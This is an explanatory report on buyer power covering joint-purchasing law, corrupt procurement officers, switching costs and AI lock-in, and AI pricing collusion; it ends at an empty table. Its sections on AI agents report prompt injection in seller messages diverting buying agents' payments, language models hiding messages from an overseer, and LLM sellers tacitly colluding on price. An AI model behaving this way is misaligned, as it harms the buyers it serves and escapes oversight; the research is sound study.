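Competition law usually allows buyers to negotiate together but not to agree secretly on what each will pay. According to Lexgo's *Horizontal Guidelines 2023*, the European Union treats buyers as a cartel if they coordinate their separate purchases without negotiating jointly with the supplier. Exchanging sensitive information outside a genuine purchasing arrangement can also make them a cartel. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) notes that a group is less likely to count as a cartel if it tells suppliers it is negotiating for its members.

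The European Commission gives the example of five recycling firms that agree on the most they will pay for used mobile phones but still negotiate individually. They are a cartel even though they buy only 12 per cent of the phones. By contrast, 150 small shops that set up a joint purchasing arrangement are probably acting lawfully despite a market share of 23 per cent, because they face two larger competitors. A genuine purchasing group is generally safe if its combined share is no more than 15 per cent in both buying and selling, but larger groups need a closer assessment.

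The Commission also accepts that a group may temporarily stop ordering to put pressure on a supplier, provided this doesn't harm competition for consumers. Requiring members to buy only through the group may be lawful if the group needs this to gain enough bargaining power. But a rule that stops members buying extra units can raise consumer prices, because the members then have less to sell.

Competing shops that buy as a group can use their suppliers to hide collusion among themselves. Doyle and Han explain the method in an article whose abstract Sokol posted online. Suppose a product costs 20 to make and consumers buy 100 − p units at a price of p. If the shops agree to pay suppliers 60 per unit, competition between them no longer pushes the retail price below 60. At that price consumers buy 40 units, and the suppliers return the extra 1,600 to the shops as fixed payments. A shop could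 cheat by secretly buying elsewhere at 20, so a commitment to buy only through the group, which also helps honest buyers, can hold the cartel together.

This risk is much smaller when members sell in different places or don't resell at all. Where they do compete, the Commission asks whether they have reason to pass on their savings. A study by Molina, cited by Dubois and colleagues, found that French retailers' buying alliances lowered the retail price of bottled water by roughly 7 per cent.

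American law makes a similar distinction, although the official guidance is in flux. In *Mandeville Island Farms* (1948), the Supreme Court ruled against sugar refiners that had agreed on what to pay beet growers. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it recognised that a purchasing cooperative can make its members more efficient, and declined to treat a cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal.

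The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The law firm Cadwalader notes that the Biden administration also withdrew health-care guidance from 1996. That guidance normally treated joint purchasing as safe if the group bought less than 35 per cent of the product sold in the market and the joint purchases accounted for less than 20 per cent of each competing member's revenue.

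In February 2026 the two authorities asked for views on new guidelines. In *New Antitrust Collaboration Guidelines Comment Deadline Approaches*, Williams Mullen expected the authorities to publish guidance after comments closed on 21 May, and advised companies to be cautious about working together until then.

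## What if whoever does the buying sides with the sellers?

Every measure described so far depends on the people who run the purchase wanting the buyer to pay less. A secret reserve price, for example, stops protecting a town once its purchasing officer reveals it to a bidder. The OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026) reports that public purchasing amounts to about 13 per cent of GDP in its member countries, and that more than half of the foreign bribery cases in an earlier review involved public contracts.

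Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied organisations in which a principal relies on a supervisor who may form a coalition with the people being supervised. Such coalitions can make supervisors work less hard and pass on less of what they know. In a tender, the purchasing officer is the supervisor and the coalition is with a bidder.

### How much does honesty have to pay?

*Auction Design and Favoritism* (Laffont and Tirole, 1989) applied this idea to two firms competing for a contract. Each firm knows its own costs, and one firm's work is worth more to the principal than the other's. The officer sometimes has proof of which firm is better. If the proof favours firm B, firm A may pay the officer to hide it.

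The officer gains nothing from hiding the proof if

**s − s₀ ≥ G/(1 + λ)**.

Here s is what the officer earns by producing the proof, s₀ is the officer's ordinary pay, and G is the extra profit A expects if the proof stays hidden. A bribe costs the firm more than the officer receives, because the firm has to disguise it, and λ measures this extra cost.

Suppose hiding the proof would raise A's expected profit by 30, and A must spend 1.50 for every 1 the officer receives (λ = 0.5). A can then afford a bribe worth at most 20 to the officer, so the principal has to pay the officer a bonus of at least 20 for producing the proof. The bonus is worthwhile only if choosing B instead of A benefits the principal by more than 20.

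When the firms differ less than this, Laffont and Tirole conclude that the principal should pay the officer a flat salary and make the favour less valuable. The principal can give the officer's report less influence over who wins. It can also let the winner keep less of any saving it makes, which reduces the profit a firm would bribe for but gives the winner less reason to keep its costs down.

A cheaper solution exists when the officer can collude with only one of the firms. Laffont and Tirole had in mind national governments that favoured domestic suppliers. At the time, domestic suppliers won over 95 per cent of public contracts in most European countries. If the foreign firm wins whenever costs are equal and nobody has produced proof of quality, the domestic firm gains nothing from the officer hiding that proof. This rule removes all the harm from favouritism in their model, but the model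 allows only two cost levels, and they doubt the rule would work as well if costs could take any value.

### Why principals limit discretion

Often the officer has only an opinion that the principal can't check, such as that one firm is more reliable. An officer who can be bribed will then give whichever opinion pays best. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the principal's best response is to ignore the officer's view of quality and treat both firms alike. If the principal can't observe the winner's costs either, this means giving the contract to the lowest bidder.

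Suppose A always offers to resurface a road for 80 and B for 90. In three tenders out of ten, B's surface would last longer, which is worth an extra 25 to the town, but only the officer can tell when. An honest officer with discretion chooses B only in those three tenders and gains the town 15 each time, an average of 4.5 per tender compared with always taking the lowest bid. A bribed officer always chooses B, which costs the town an average of 2.5 per tender on the same comparison. On these figures, the town should allow discretion unless B bribes the officer in more than about 64 per cent of tenders. If B also raises its price to 100 when it bribes the officer, that limit falls to about 26 per cent.

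Fixed scoring formulas remove less discretion than they appear to. Laffont and Tirole describe American electricity companies that had to invite bids from independent generators and published the weights they would use to score them. Virginia Power gave economic factors a weight of 70 per cent, while Boston Edison gave price only 25 per cent. The companies also judged for themselves how likely a generator was to go bankrupt, so they could still help a bidder they favoured.

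Giving officials less discretion may also help a bidding ring. Always giving the contract to the lowest bidder protects the town from a corrupt engineer, but it rules out the unpredictable quality scores that disrupted the ring in Japan.

### How a corrupt officer can sustain collusion

*Corruption and Competition in Procurement Auctions* (Compte, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Verdier, 2005) shows that if the procurement officer lets firms change their bids in return for a bribe, the price can rise by much more than the bribe the firms add to their costs.

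Suppose three firms can each do a job for 60, the town will pay at most 100, and the officer accepts bribes of up to 5, because anything larger would attract attention. All three firms bid 100 and offer the officer 5, and the officer picks one of them at random. Each firm's expected profit is a third of 35, or 11.7.

In an honest sealed tender, a firm could bid 90 and take the whole contract. Here the officer shows that bid to the other two firms and lets them match it for a bribe. All three then have an equal chance of winning, but the winner earns only 25, so the firm that cut its price expects 8.3 instead of the 11.7 it would expect at a price of 100. Undercutting therefore doesn't pay even in a single tender, and the firms can keep the price at 100 without caring about future profits or meeting to agree on it. If the bribe had only added to their costs, without letting them match bids,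 competition would have brought the price down to 65.

A limit on bribes doesn't help the town in this example. If the officer could accept any amount, the firms might offer almost 40 each, and the town would still pay 100. The limit only lets the firms keep more of the money. The OECD, summarising Compte and colleagues, reports that limiting the size of bribes or tightening controls on officials is often ineffective, while stopping firms from bribing or attracting firms without corrupt connections can restore competition.

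An honest fourth firm with the same cost of 60 could bid just under 65. None of the others could match that and still afford the bribe, so the town would save 35. But if the honest firm's cost were 70, the others could match any bid that covered it. The honest firm would lose every time and might stop bidding. Compte and colleagues likewise find that controls on only some of the firms restore price competition under certain conditions.

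In *Competitive Procurement with Corruption* (Burguet and Che, 2004), the officer instead sells a better assessment of a firm's proposal. Suppose firm E's offer deserves 110 points and firm F's deserves 100, but the officer can add 20 points to either. Without corruption, E is certain to win. With corruption, E would have to spend so much to guarantee a win that it sometimes loses to F's worse offer.

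Burguet and Che advise the buyer to give quality less weight relative to price, much as Laffont and Tirole do. A buyer might normally handicap the more efficient firm to make it bid lower. With a corrupt officer, Burguet and Che find that the buyer should handicap it less, and perhaps even favour it. But putting more weight on price doesn't help when the officer can let firms revise their prices, so the buyer has to make sure that nobody can change a bid after the deadline.

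Opening the bids in public would do this, but it would also help a ring monitor its members. An electronic system that locks each bid until the deadline and records every later change avoids both problems, provided the officer can't alter the record.

### The officer as organiser

An officer can also run the bidding ring. Laffont and Tirole, borrowing a phrase from Krattenmaker and Salop, describe a "cartel ringmaster" who makes a separate secret deal with each firm to claim high costs. They didn't work out the best defence against this. In Paris, one man organised the rigging of most of City Hall's construction and maintenance contracts between 1985 and 1994, and later admitted his role. The firms' bribes financed political parties.

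Lambert-Mogiliansky and Sonin (2005), in *Collusive market-sharing and corruption in procurement*, explain why such partnerships suit both sides. When firms collude, the winner earns more, so the officer's decision about who wins becomes more valuable. The officer can use that decision to enforce the firms' agreement, for instance by denying contracts to any firm that cheats.

They also find that with corruption, collusion is more likely when each firm is small relative to the market. This is the opposite of the basic model's result, so a buyer that suspects corruption shouldn't take a long list of bidders as proof of competition.

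### Quebec and Italy

In Montreal, there were allegations that firms had rigged bids for the city's asphalt contracts and bribed officials. Police began to investigate in 2009. *Bid Rigging and Entry Deterrence in Public Procurement* (Clark, Coviello, Gauthier and Shneyerov, 2018) compares what happened next with what happened in Quebec City, where nobody had made such allegations. In Montreal, more firms entered and bid, and prices fell. New competitors explained only a small part of the fall, so most of the overcharge seems to have come from coordination among the existing firms.

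The Charbonneau Commission, a public inquiry into Quebec's construction industry, heard how officials had helped colluding contractors. Inflated cost estimates make rigged bids look reasonable, and one retired Montreal engineer testified that he had taken about 700,000 Canadian dollars from contractors and inflated the city's estimates.

The investigation threatened firms and officials together, so we can't tell from the fall in prices how much of the damage came from corruption. Quebec City may also be a less clean comparison than it first appeared. *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026), from the business lobby Business at OECD, lists bid rigging on municipal infrastructure contracts there among the cases that Canada's Competition Bureau pursued in 2024 and 2025. If asphalt prices in Quebec City had also been rigged, and the investigation had lowered them, the comparison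 would understate the effect in Montreal.

Officials can also waste money without gaining anything from it. *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) examined what Italian public bodies paid for standard goods. It separated active waste, which benefits the official, from passive waste, which comes from things like poor skills or cumbersome rules.

Bandiera and colleagues could tell the two kinds of waste apart because a national purchasing agency sometimes negotiated a price at which any public body could buy. An official who overpays through incompetence has every reason to accept the cheaper deal, while one who takes a cut from a supplier has a reason to refuse it, because accepting would end that income. The researchers compared public bodies' purchases with and without such deals and estimated that passive waste, such as overpayment through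 incompetence, made up 83 per cent of the total.

On that estimate, a reform that ended corruption but changed nothing else would recover 17 euros of every 100 wasted. It could cost money overall if it gave competent officials too much paperwork. But the study covered standard goods, whose prices are fairly easy to compare. A bribed engineer can hide an overcharge much more easily in a road contract, so corruption probably accounts for a larger share of waste in construction.

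### Do the usual remedies work?

Rotating staff makes it harder for an officer and a supplier to build up trust. Suppose a supplier gains 15 from each favour and has promised to pay the officer 10 afterwards. If it keeps the 10, it gets no more favours. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period and no rotation, future favours are worth 45 to the supplier, net of bribes, so it pays the officer. If the officer has an even chance of being moved each period, future favours are worth only about 4, so the supplier would rather keep the 10. An officer who expects this won't do the favour.

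Another reason for rotation, according to Idowu and colleagues, is that officials who work with an industry for years can adopt its outlook without taking a bribe. But each new officer has to learn the market. Where most waste is passive, as in the Italian study, frequent rotation may cost more than it saves.

Separating roles makes a supplier bribe more people. If firm A can afford bribes totalling 20 and each officer wants at least 12 to take the risk, A can bribe one officer but not two. Laffont and Tirole cite the US Air Force, where one team rated the bids, a separate official chose the winner and a council reviewed the process. Separating roles requires several groups with the same technical knowledge, which is expensive, and it fails if the groups collude.

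Audits reduce the bonus needed to keep an officer honest. If an officer who takes a bribe has a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, the expected loss is 10, and the bonus in the earlier example can fall from 20 to 10. When one officer runs many tenders, an auditor can also check who wins them. One win by a favoured firm is weak evidence of corruption, but an auditor has good reason to ask the officer for an explanation if that firm wins 19 of 20 tenders against equally good rivals.

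The patterns can be hard to interpret. The OECD reports that the share of European contracts with only one bidder rose from about 23.5 per cent in 2011 to over 40 per cent in 2021. Some of those tenders may have been written for one supplier or rigged by a ring, but others may have been too complicated to attract more bids. In Italian data, the number of bidders and the type of procedure predicted corruption poorly on their own. Adding information on subcontracting and location improved the predictions considerably.

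Losing bidders can act as auditors if they can appeal. After a 1984 law made appeals easier in the United States, firms filed more than 3,000 protests a year. Laffont and Tirole note that many protesters then dropped their complaints in return for large payments from the winner. A ring could use the same procedure to pay its losing members. Honest firms may also stay silent for fear of losing later contracts.

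Competition authorities can also uncover a ring through a confession, and many offer leniency to the first member that reports it. A firm that has also paid bribes has less reason to come forward, because leniency for collusion may not protect it from prosecution for corruption. Business at OECD reports that leniency applications in the countries surveyed fell from 577 in 2015 to 210 in 2020, though it mainly blames private lawsuits and the cost and uncertainty of applying in several countries.

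When one authority finds evidence, another may not be able to use it. In a case about 24 railway tenders, Italian courts let the competition authority use phone calls that criminal investigators had intercepted. But Latvia's Supreme Court recently refused to allow similar evidence from an anti-corruption agency against an alleged construction cartel.

### When the purchasing officer is an AI buying agent

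A buyer that lets an AI agent choose suppliers has the same three-party problem. A seller can't hand the agent cash, but it can pay the company that operates the agent, much as suppliers pay the purchasing groups of American hospitals. The agent can also serve the buyer badly without any payment. A seller may manipulate it with false claims or hidden instructions, or the agent may be biased towards some offers for reasons the buyer doesn't share. Neither is collusion, which would require the agent and a seller to coordinate to keep the buyer's price high.

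Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested AI buying agents for bias in a mock online shop by randomly changing products' positions, prices, ratings and labels and recording what the agents chose. All the models favoured the top row of the page but differed in which column they preferred. They also avoided products marked as sponsored and favoured those the platform endorsed. A seller could gain substantial market share when a second AI agent made small changes to its product description to suit the buying agents.

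*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which AI buying agents dealt with AI agents selling for businesses such as restaurants. The buying agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality. In tests where some sellers tried to manipulate the buying agents, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack, but hidden instructions in the sellers' messages led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the dishonest sellers.

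In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently tended to choose the option described by a language model. A comparison with a small group of human judges suggested that better writing did not fully explain this preference.

The hidden instructions are a clear case of manipulation. The preferences for certain positions, early offers and AI-written text are biases, which sellers can learn to exploit. None of the three studies shows an agent coordinating with a seller against its user. The models tested are no longer the most capable, so newer agents may have weaker or different biases.

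Bias can nevertheless help sellers to collude. When agents accept the first offer, a seller that undercuts wins fewer customers, as happens when drivers don't compare petrol prices. With three sellers that are equally likely to answer first, the lowest discount factor at which collusion holds falls from 0.67 to 0.50 if half the agents behave this way. If every agent does, a seller gains nothing by undercutting, as when a corrupt officer lets rivals match a lower bid.

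### When buyer and seller use the same base model

A seller that uses the same base model as the buying agent can practise on its own copy of the buyer, which it couldn't do with a human purchasing officer. The seller can't see the user's private instructions, such as a limit of 100, but it can try thousands of offers and find out which wording gets the copy to accept a high price.

A shared model might also favour text that resembles its own. Experiments by Laurito and colleagues make this plausible, but a general preference for AI-written text would help every seller that used AI, whichever model it chose. To detect favouritism towards one model's text, a buyer would have to compare offers that had the same terms but were written by different models.

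A buying agent could in principle coordinate secretly with a seller. Idowu and colleagues cite research in which language models hid messages in ordinary text and an overseer couldn't detect them. But the buying agent would also need a reason to help the seller. Sharing a base model with the seller's agent isn't a sufficient reason, since the two agents have different instructions and may have been trained differently. The more obvious conflict of interest arises when the company that operates the buying agent also earns money from the seller.

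The remedies for human officers have to change for AI agents. A bonus for honesty would not correct an agent's bias towards the first offer, but audits become much easier. A buyer can present the same two offers 1,000 times in random order, which it could never do with a human officer. If the offers are equally good and the agent picks the first one listed 700 times, it is biased towards that position. Choosing at random among several base models, the equivalent of staff rotation, makes it harder for sellers to tailor their offers to one of them.

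A second agent can check the first one's choices, but if both run on the same base model, they may share the same weakness. The buyer can also limit the agent's discretion by reducing each offer to a price, a delivery date and a warranty before the agent sees it. This removes persuasive wording and most hidden instructions, but also any information about quality that doesn't fit into those three fields.

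## How do switching costs and dependence take buyer power away?

A buyer gains nothing from a cheaper offer if switching suppliers would cost more than it saves. A switching cost is what a buyer loses by changing supplier, in money, time, data or quality. For example, a clinic that changes its records software has to transfer its files and retrain its staff. If that costs the clinic 15 and a rival charges 60 a year, the current supplier can charge almost 75 for the coming year without losing the clinic.

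A locked-in customer is valuable, so sellers may compete hard to win one. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, start with two sellers, one customer and two periods. Suppose it costs either seller 60 a year to supply the clinic. Whichever seller wins the first year can charge 75 in the second and earn 15. Each is therefore willing to lose up to 15 in the first year, and competition brings the first-year price down to 45. Over two years the clinic pays 120, the same as if switching were free.

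| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is free | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Switching costs 15, and sellers compete fully for the first contract | 45 | 75 | 120 |
| Sellers spend 10 of the expected profit on marketing | 55 | 75 | 130 |
| Sellers agree not to discount the first contract | 60 | 75 | 135 |

The early discount repays the clinic only if competition makes sellers give up all their future profit through a lower first-year price. This is difficult when the switching cost is very large. If switching cost 70, the supplier could charge 130 in the second year, and a seller would have to pay the clinic 10 to take the software in the first. Farrell and Klemperer point out that very low introductory prices can attract customers who leave once the offer ends.

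The discount can also go to a different buyer from the one who later pays the high price. In 2001 Britain's Office of Fair Trading found that the drug company NAPP charged hospitals less than a tenth of what it charged in the community, where follow-on sales took place. The regulator then limited the community price to five times the hospital price.

Even when the total is fair, the pattern of prices can be wasteful. If the clinic pays per licence, at a price of 45 it buys licences that are worth only 50 to it but cost 60 to supply. At 75 it goes without licences that are worth 70 to it and would also cost 60 to supply.

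A customer that stays for many years doesn't necessarily pay 15 above cost each year. In a version of the model with free entry, new customers pay c − ρδs and existing ones pay s more than that, where c is the seller's cost, s the switching cost, ρ the chance that the customer still needs the product next year and δ the discount factor. If c is 60, s is 15 and ρδ is 0.8, new customers pay 48 and existing ones 63. The yearly mark-up of 3 on existing customers has a present value of 15, so a locked-in customer is worth its switching cost to the supplier.

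This result assumes that any number of sellers can enter. If there are only a few sellers and each charges all its customers the same price, a seller with many existing customers has less reason to cut its price for new ones. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs usually raise prices, though not in every model. They cite Viard's study of American toll-free telephone numbers, which found that the largest company cut its prices substantially once customers could keep their numbers when they switched companies.

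Switching costs also weaken a buyer's threat to bring in a new supplier. A newcomer that needs many customers has to undercut the established sellers by enough to cover those customers' switching costs. Partly for this reason, Britain's Competition Commission blocked a merger between the banks Lloyds TSB and Abbey National in 2001, although Abbey National had only 5 per cent of the market.

### Does lock-in help sellers collude?

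Suppose two sellers with a unit cost of 60 charge a collusive price of 100 and serve 50 customers each. Each seller earns 2,000 per period. If switching is free, a seller can slightly undercut the other, win all its customers and earn almost 4,000, so collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.50.

If switching costs each customer 10, a seller has to cut its price to just under 90 to win its rival's customers, and earns only 3,000. It then has 100 locked-in customers, so when its rival charges 60 in the price war, it can charge them 70 and earn 1,000 per period. The threshold is therefore (3,000 − 2,000)/(3,000 − 1,000), which is again 0.50. It would fall to 0.33 if the price war still left the seller with nothing.

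In this example, the two effects cancel out for any switching cost below 20. Above 20, undercutting gains a seller nothing, and the two sellers can collude even if they don't care about future profits. The balance also depends on how the rival responds to undercutting. If the rival sells below cost to win customers back, the undercutter earns less during the price war, which makes collusion easier.

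Economists with fuller models disagree about which effect is stronger. Padilla (1993), in *Revisiting Dynamic Duopoly with Consumer Switching Costs*, concluded that switching costs make tacit collusion harder because sellers cannot punish one another as severely. In his model, new customers arrive every period, stay for two periods and consider only the current price.

Anderson, Kumar and Rajiv (2004), in a comment on Padilla's article, corrected his account of how sellers compete when they aren't colluding, and showed that the effect on collusion depends on the size of the switching cost. Collusion becomes easier as the switching cost rises to a quarter of the most a customer would pay, because an undercutter has to offer a larger discount to win its rival's customers. Beyond that point, the undercutter does better to take only new customers, whom it can win with a tiny price cut. Higher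 switching costs then make the price war milder without making undercutting less profitable, so collusion becomes harder. By their formulas, the lowest discount factor at which collusion holds is 0.50 when switching is free and 0.67 when switching costs are very high.

Customers who think ahead change the result. Roig (2021), in *Collusive equilibria with switching costs*, modelled two sellers that cannot see each other's prices and start a price war when either loses part of its half of the market. He found that switching costs make collusion easier however many customers there are. But with only a few customers, very patient sellers cannot collude at all, which is the opposite of what the basic condition predicts.

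This is because each of those customers can start a price war by switching. If the sellers are patient, they will compete fiercely for locked-in customers once collusion ends, so a customer expects low prices for a long time. Those savings can exceed the cost of switching, so the seller trying to win the customer may not need to offer a discount. In a market with many customers, one customer's switch would not start a price war, so each waits for a discount large enough to cover its own switching cost.

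Roig's model seems a better guide for large organisations, which usually consider future prices before signing a contract. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that neither their description of competition nor Padilla's holds if customers look ahead. But Roig's argument requires a buyer so large that its departure would start a price war, and many companies that buy software are much smaller.

Farrell and Klemperer mention two further ways lock-in may help sellers. A price cut large enough to move a locked-in customer is easy for rivals to notice. Sellers can also divide a market without discussing it, by leaving one another's existing customers alone. But if collusion is easier once customers are locked in, sellers have more reason to compete for them beforehand. Economists have modelled these arguments less thoroughly.

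### Cloud computing

Cloud providers rent out computing power and storage. British customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, according to the *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Fewer than 1 per cent of customers change provider in a year. Larger customers often use more than one provider but still spend most of their money with one.

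Microsoft and Amazon's AWS each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market for basic computing services in Britain and the European Economic Area, while Google, the third largest, had 5 to 10 per cent. The CMA found that the two leaders had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years. It calculated that prices 5 per cent above the competitive level would cost British customers about an extra £500 million a year, but this was an illustration, not an estimate of the actual overcharge.

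The CMA found that few customers switch and identified what stops them. Providers charge egress fees for moving data out, and their services have different features and interfaces, so customers who switch have to rewrite software and retrain staff. Evidence of these barriers strengthens the CMA's case because low switching alone would be weak evidence of a problem. Satisfied customers also stay, and a supplier may keep its prices low for fear of losing them. The CMA found that each of the two largest providers had market power of its own, which doesn't depend on collusion between them.

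Egress fees are the easiest of these barriers to remove, but they may not be the largest. Suppose a company spends £100,000 a year on cloud services, and a rival would charge 8 per cent less. If moving costs £5,000 in fees and £30,000 in engineers' time, the company needs about four years and five months to recover the cost. Abolishing the fees would shorten this by only seven or eight months.

The European Union's Data Act addresses both kinds of barrier. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. Providers can require no more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave, and they normally have 30 days to complete the move. Until 12 January 2027 they may charge for switching, but no more than it costs them, and after that they may charge nothing. They can still recover the cost of transferring data for a customer that uses two clouds at once, so the law does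 less for a buyer that wants to keep a second supplier than for one that leaves completely.

British customers don't have the same rights. According to the CMA's *Appendix N* on egress fees, IBM said it would charge switching customers in the EU at cost until January 2027 and nothing afterwards, but would not extend this to Britain.

The CMA's investigation recommended considering Microsoft and AWS for special regulation instead of imposing remedies itself. The law firm Steptoe reports that the authority later accepted voluntary commitments. In *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026), Microsoft announced changes to its British fees, switching arrangements and compatibility with other clouds. It had already abolished egress fees for customers who leave its cloud entirely. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft and AWS would now also waive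 these fees for British customers who move a single service.

### What ties a customer to an AI provider?

A company that changed AI provider would have to move more than its data. Its staff may have spent months adjusting prompts (the written instructions a model follows) to suit one model. It may also have paid for fine-tuning, which trains a model further on the company's own examples. It can usually take the examples with it but not the provider's model, so it would have to pay for the training again.

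A company's AI agent may have built up a memory of past work that another provider's agent can't use, and the company may have connected the agent to its email, accounts and customer records. Employees learn what one model does well and where it makes mistakes. Before relying on a new model, the company has to test it on its own tasks, which can be expensive if an error could harm a patient or lose a court case.

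Other features of the market make switching easier. Many providers accept requests in similar formats, so a programmer may need to change only a few lines of code to try another model. Routing software can send each request to whichever model is cheapest or best for it. A company that uses AI to summarise public documents may be able to switch in an afternoon, while one whose AI agent has handled its insurance claims for two years may need months.

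Frequent new models also lower the cost of changing provider. Suppose a company spends 100,000 a year on AI, a rival would charge 20 per cent less, and moving would cost 30,000. The company would recover that cost in 18 months. But if its current provider is about to retire its model, the company will have to spend perhaps 20,000 on retesting even if it stays. Changing provider then costs only 10,000 more than staying, which the company recovers in six months. The best time to ask for rival offers is therefore just before an upgrade.

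Surveys suggest that companies use many models but seldom leave a provider. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in 2025 that 37 per cent of the companies it surveyed used five or more models, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that 11 per cent of respondents had changed provider in the past year. Another 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23 per cent had made no change.

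Both firms invest in AI companies, and the market changes so fast that their figures may already be out of date. Even so, in these figures companies changed AI provider far more often than British customers changed cloud provider, although the surveys and the CMA measured different things. A company that uses five models can't necessarily switch between them. If it uses one for coding and another for customer service, and neither can replace the other, it depends on both.

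### When a supplier leaves the buyer

A provider can also stop selling to a buyer. Cursor, a tool for programmers made by Anysphere, offers models from several companies. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced that it would buy Anysphere for $60 billion, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. Fortune (2026) described the purchase as a way to compete with other coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex.

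On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor. Its statement, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), proposed 12 November as the last day and said that Cursor would not receive future models. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed ownership. OpenAI said that Musk's companies had broken its terms before and that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow them.

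OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave, since a competitor now owned Cursor. The research company IDC argued in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision strengthened Codex and turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Both explanations could be true, and neither involves collusion, because OpenAI acted alone.

The notice gave Cursor 76 days. Cursor could continue without OpenAI's models because it already offered other companies' models. Its customers could also keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor by buying access directly from OpenAI. A company that had built its product only on OpenAI's models would have had to rewrite and retest everything in the same 76 days.

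Cursor's customers hadn't agreed to the clause that let OpenAI withdraw and may not have known about it. A company that buys an AI tool therefore needs to know the terms of its own contract, which models the tool depends on, and when the providers of those models can withdraw.

### Contract terms that keep a buyer free to leave

A buyer has most bargaining power before it signs, when sellers are still competing for its business. Memorandum M-25-22, which the US Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, tells federal agencies buying AI to use that moment to protect themselves against lock-in, through terms on knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and transparent prices. It also restricts vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. Training on that data could give the current vendor an advantage over rivals in the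 next tender.

American agencies faced the same problem with mainframe computers. Farrell and Klemperer cite research by Greenstein, who found that in the 1970s agencies tended to buy again from the same vendor, even after allowing for other reasons to prefer it. Late in the decade, some agencies used their purchasing rules to make rival suppliers' machines compatible with each other.

For an AI service, portability means the customer can export its prompts, fine-tuning examples, stored memory and test results in a form that other providers can read. Exit terms should also cover what happens when a provider withdraws a model. If a hospital needs six months to test a replacement, a contract that allows three months' notice leaves the hospital without a tested model for three months.

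A price cap at renewal prevents the supplier from adding the buyer's cost of leaving to the price. If the clinic's contract caps the second year's price at 60, competing sellers will no longer offer 45 in the first year, and the two-year total stays at 120. The cap saves money when sellers would not have given the full first-year discount. If the sellers had agreed among themselves to charge 60 in the first year, the cap lowers the total from 135 to 120.

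A supplier can get around a price cap by lowering quality. Farrell and Klemperer mention Farrell and Shapiro's argument that capping price without specifying quality can be worse than having no cap, because the supplier may then exploit the customer in a more wasteful way. For example, a cap on the price per word of an AI model's output doesn't help much if the next version uses twice as many words for the same task. A cap on the cost of a finished task, with a minimum score on the customer's own tests, is harder to evade.

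Some buyers might prefer a promise that they will always pay the same price as new customers. This protects them when prices fall, but it gives the supplier a reason not to offer new customers discounts, as in the concrete example.

The buyer can also commit to ignoring its switching cost when it compares bids, a strategy that Cabral and Greenstein studied. The clinic's supplier then has to match a rival's 60 instead of charging 75. But the clinic has to keep its word even if the supplier's own cost has risen to 65. The rival then wins at just under 65 and the clinic pays another 15 to move, so it spends almost 80 instead of the 75 it would have paid by staying.

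Maintaining a second supplier, as the Air Force did with its engines, lowers the switching cost itself. Suppose the clinic spends 2 a year on keeping a second system ready, cutting its switching cost from 15 to 5. The highest price its main supplier can charge in the second year falls from 75 to 65, so the clinic saves 8 after paying for the second system. It gets that saving only if it has already received the early discount or would never have been offered one, because sellers who expect the clinic to be free to leave will offer a first-year discount of only 5.

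Against colluding sellers, the benefit can be larger. In the example with 100 customers, no seller gains by undercutting if switching costs 25. If customers reduce that to 5, a seller that undercuts earns 3,500 instead of 2,000, and the sellers can collude only if their discount factor is at least 0.50. A customer buying AI services could lower its switching cost by sending a tenth of its requests to a second provider and running its tests on both whenever either releases a new model. The second provider should use a different base model, because two services built on the same model may both stop working if the developer withdraws it.

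## Do AI selling agents collude, and can purchasing rules stop them?

Pricing algorithms can learn to collude without being told to and without exchanging messages. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed this with simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running score for each price in each situation and gradually settles on the prices with the best scores. The sellers ended up charging well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price over several periods.

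Q-learning agents needed a very large number of periods to reach prices above the competitive level, which made the result easy to dismiss. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents into the same simulated market. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), these agents had a plain instruction to maximise long-run profit, a record of recent periods and only 300 periods to play. They also charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had trained them for this market.

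There is some evidence from real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that pricing algorithms raised margins at German petrol stations only where all the local competitors used them.

### Do differences between sellers prevent collusion?

Most early experiments used identical sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. The agents ran on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model, and sold a product that cost 1 dollar to make. They could see up to 100 past periods of their own prices, sales and profits and, in most tests, their rivals' prices. They were not given the demand formula. Patient agents were told to use a discount factor of 0.95, and impatient ones 0.

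A run ended when prices had stayed within 5 per cent of one another for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price |
|---|---|---|
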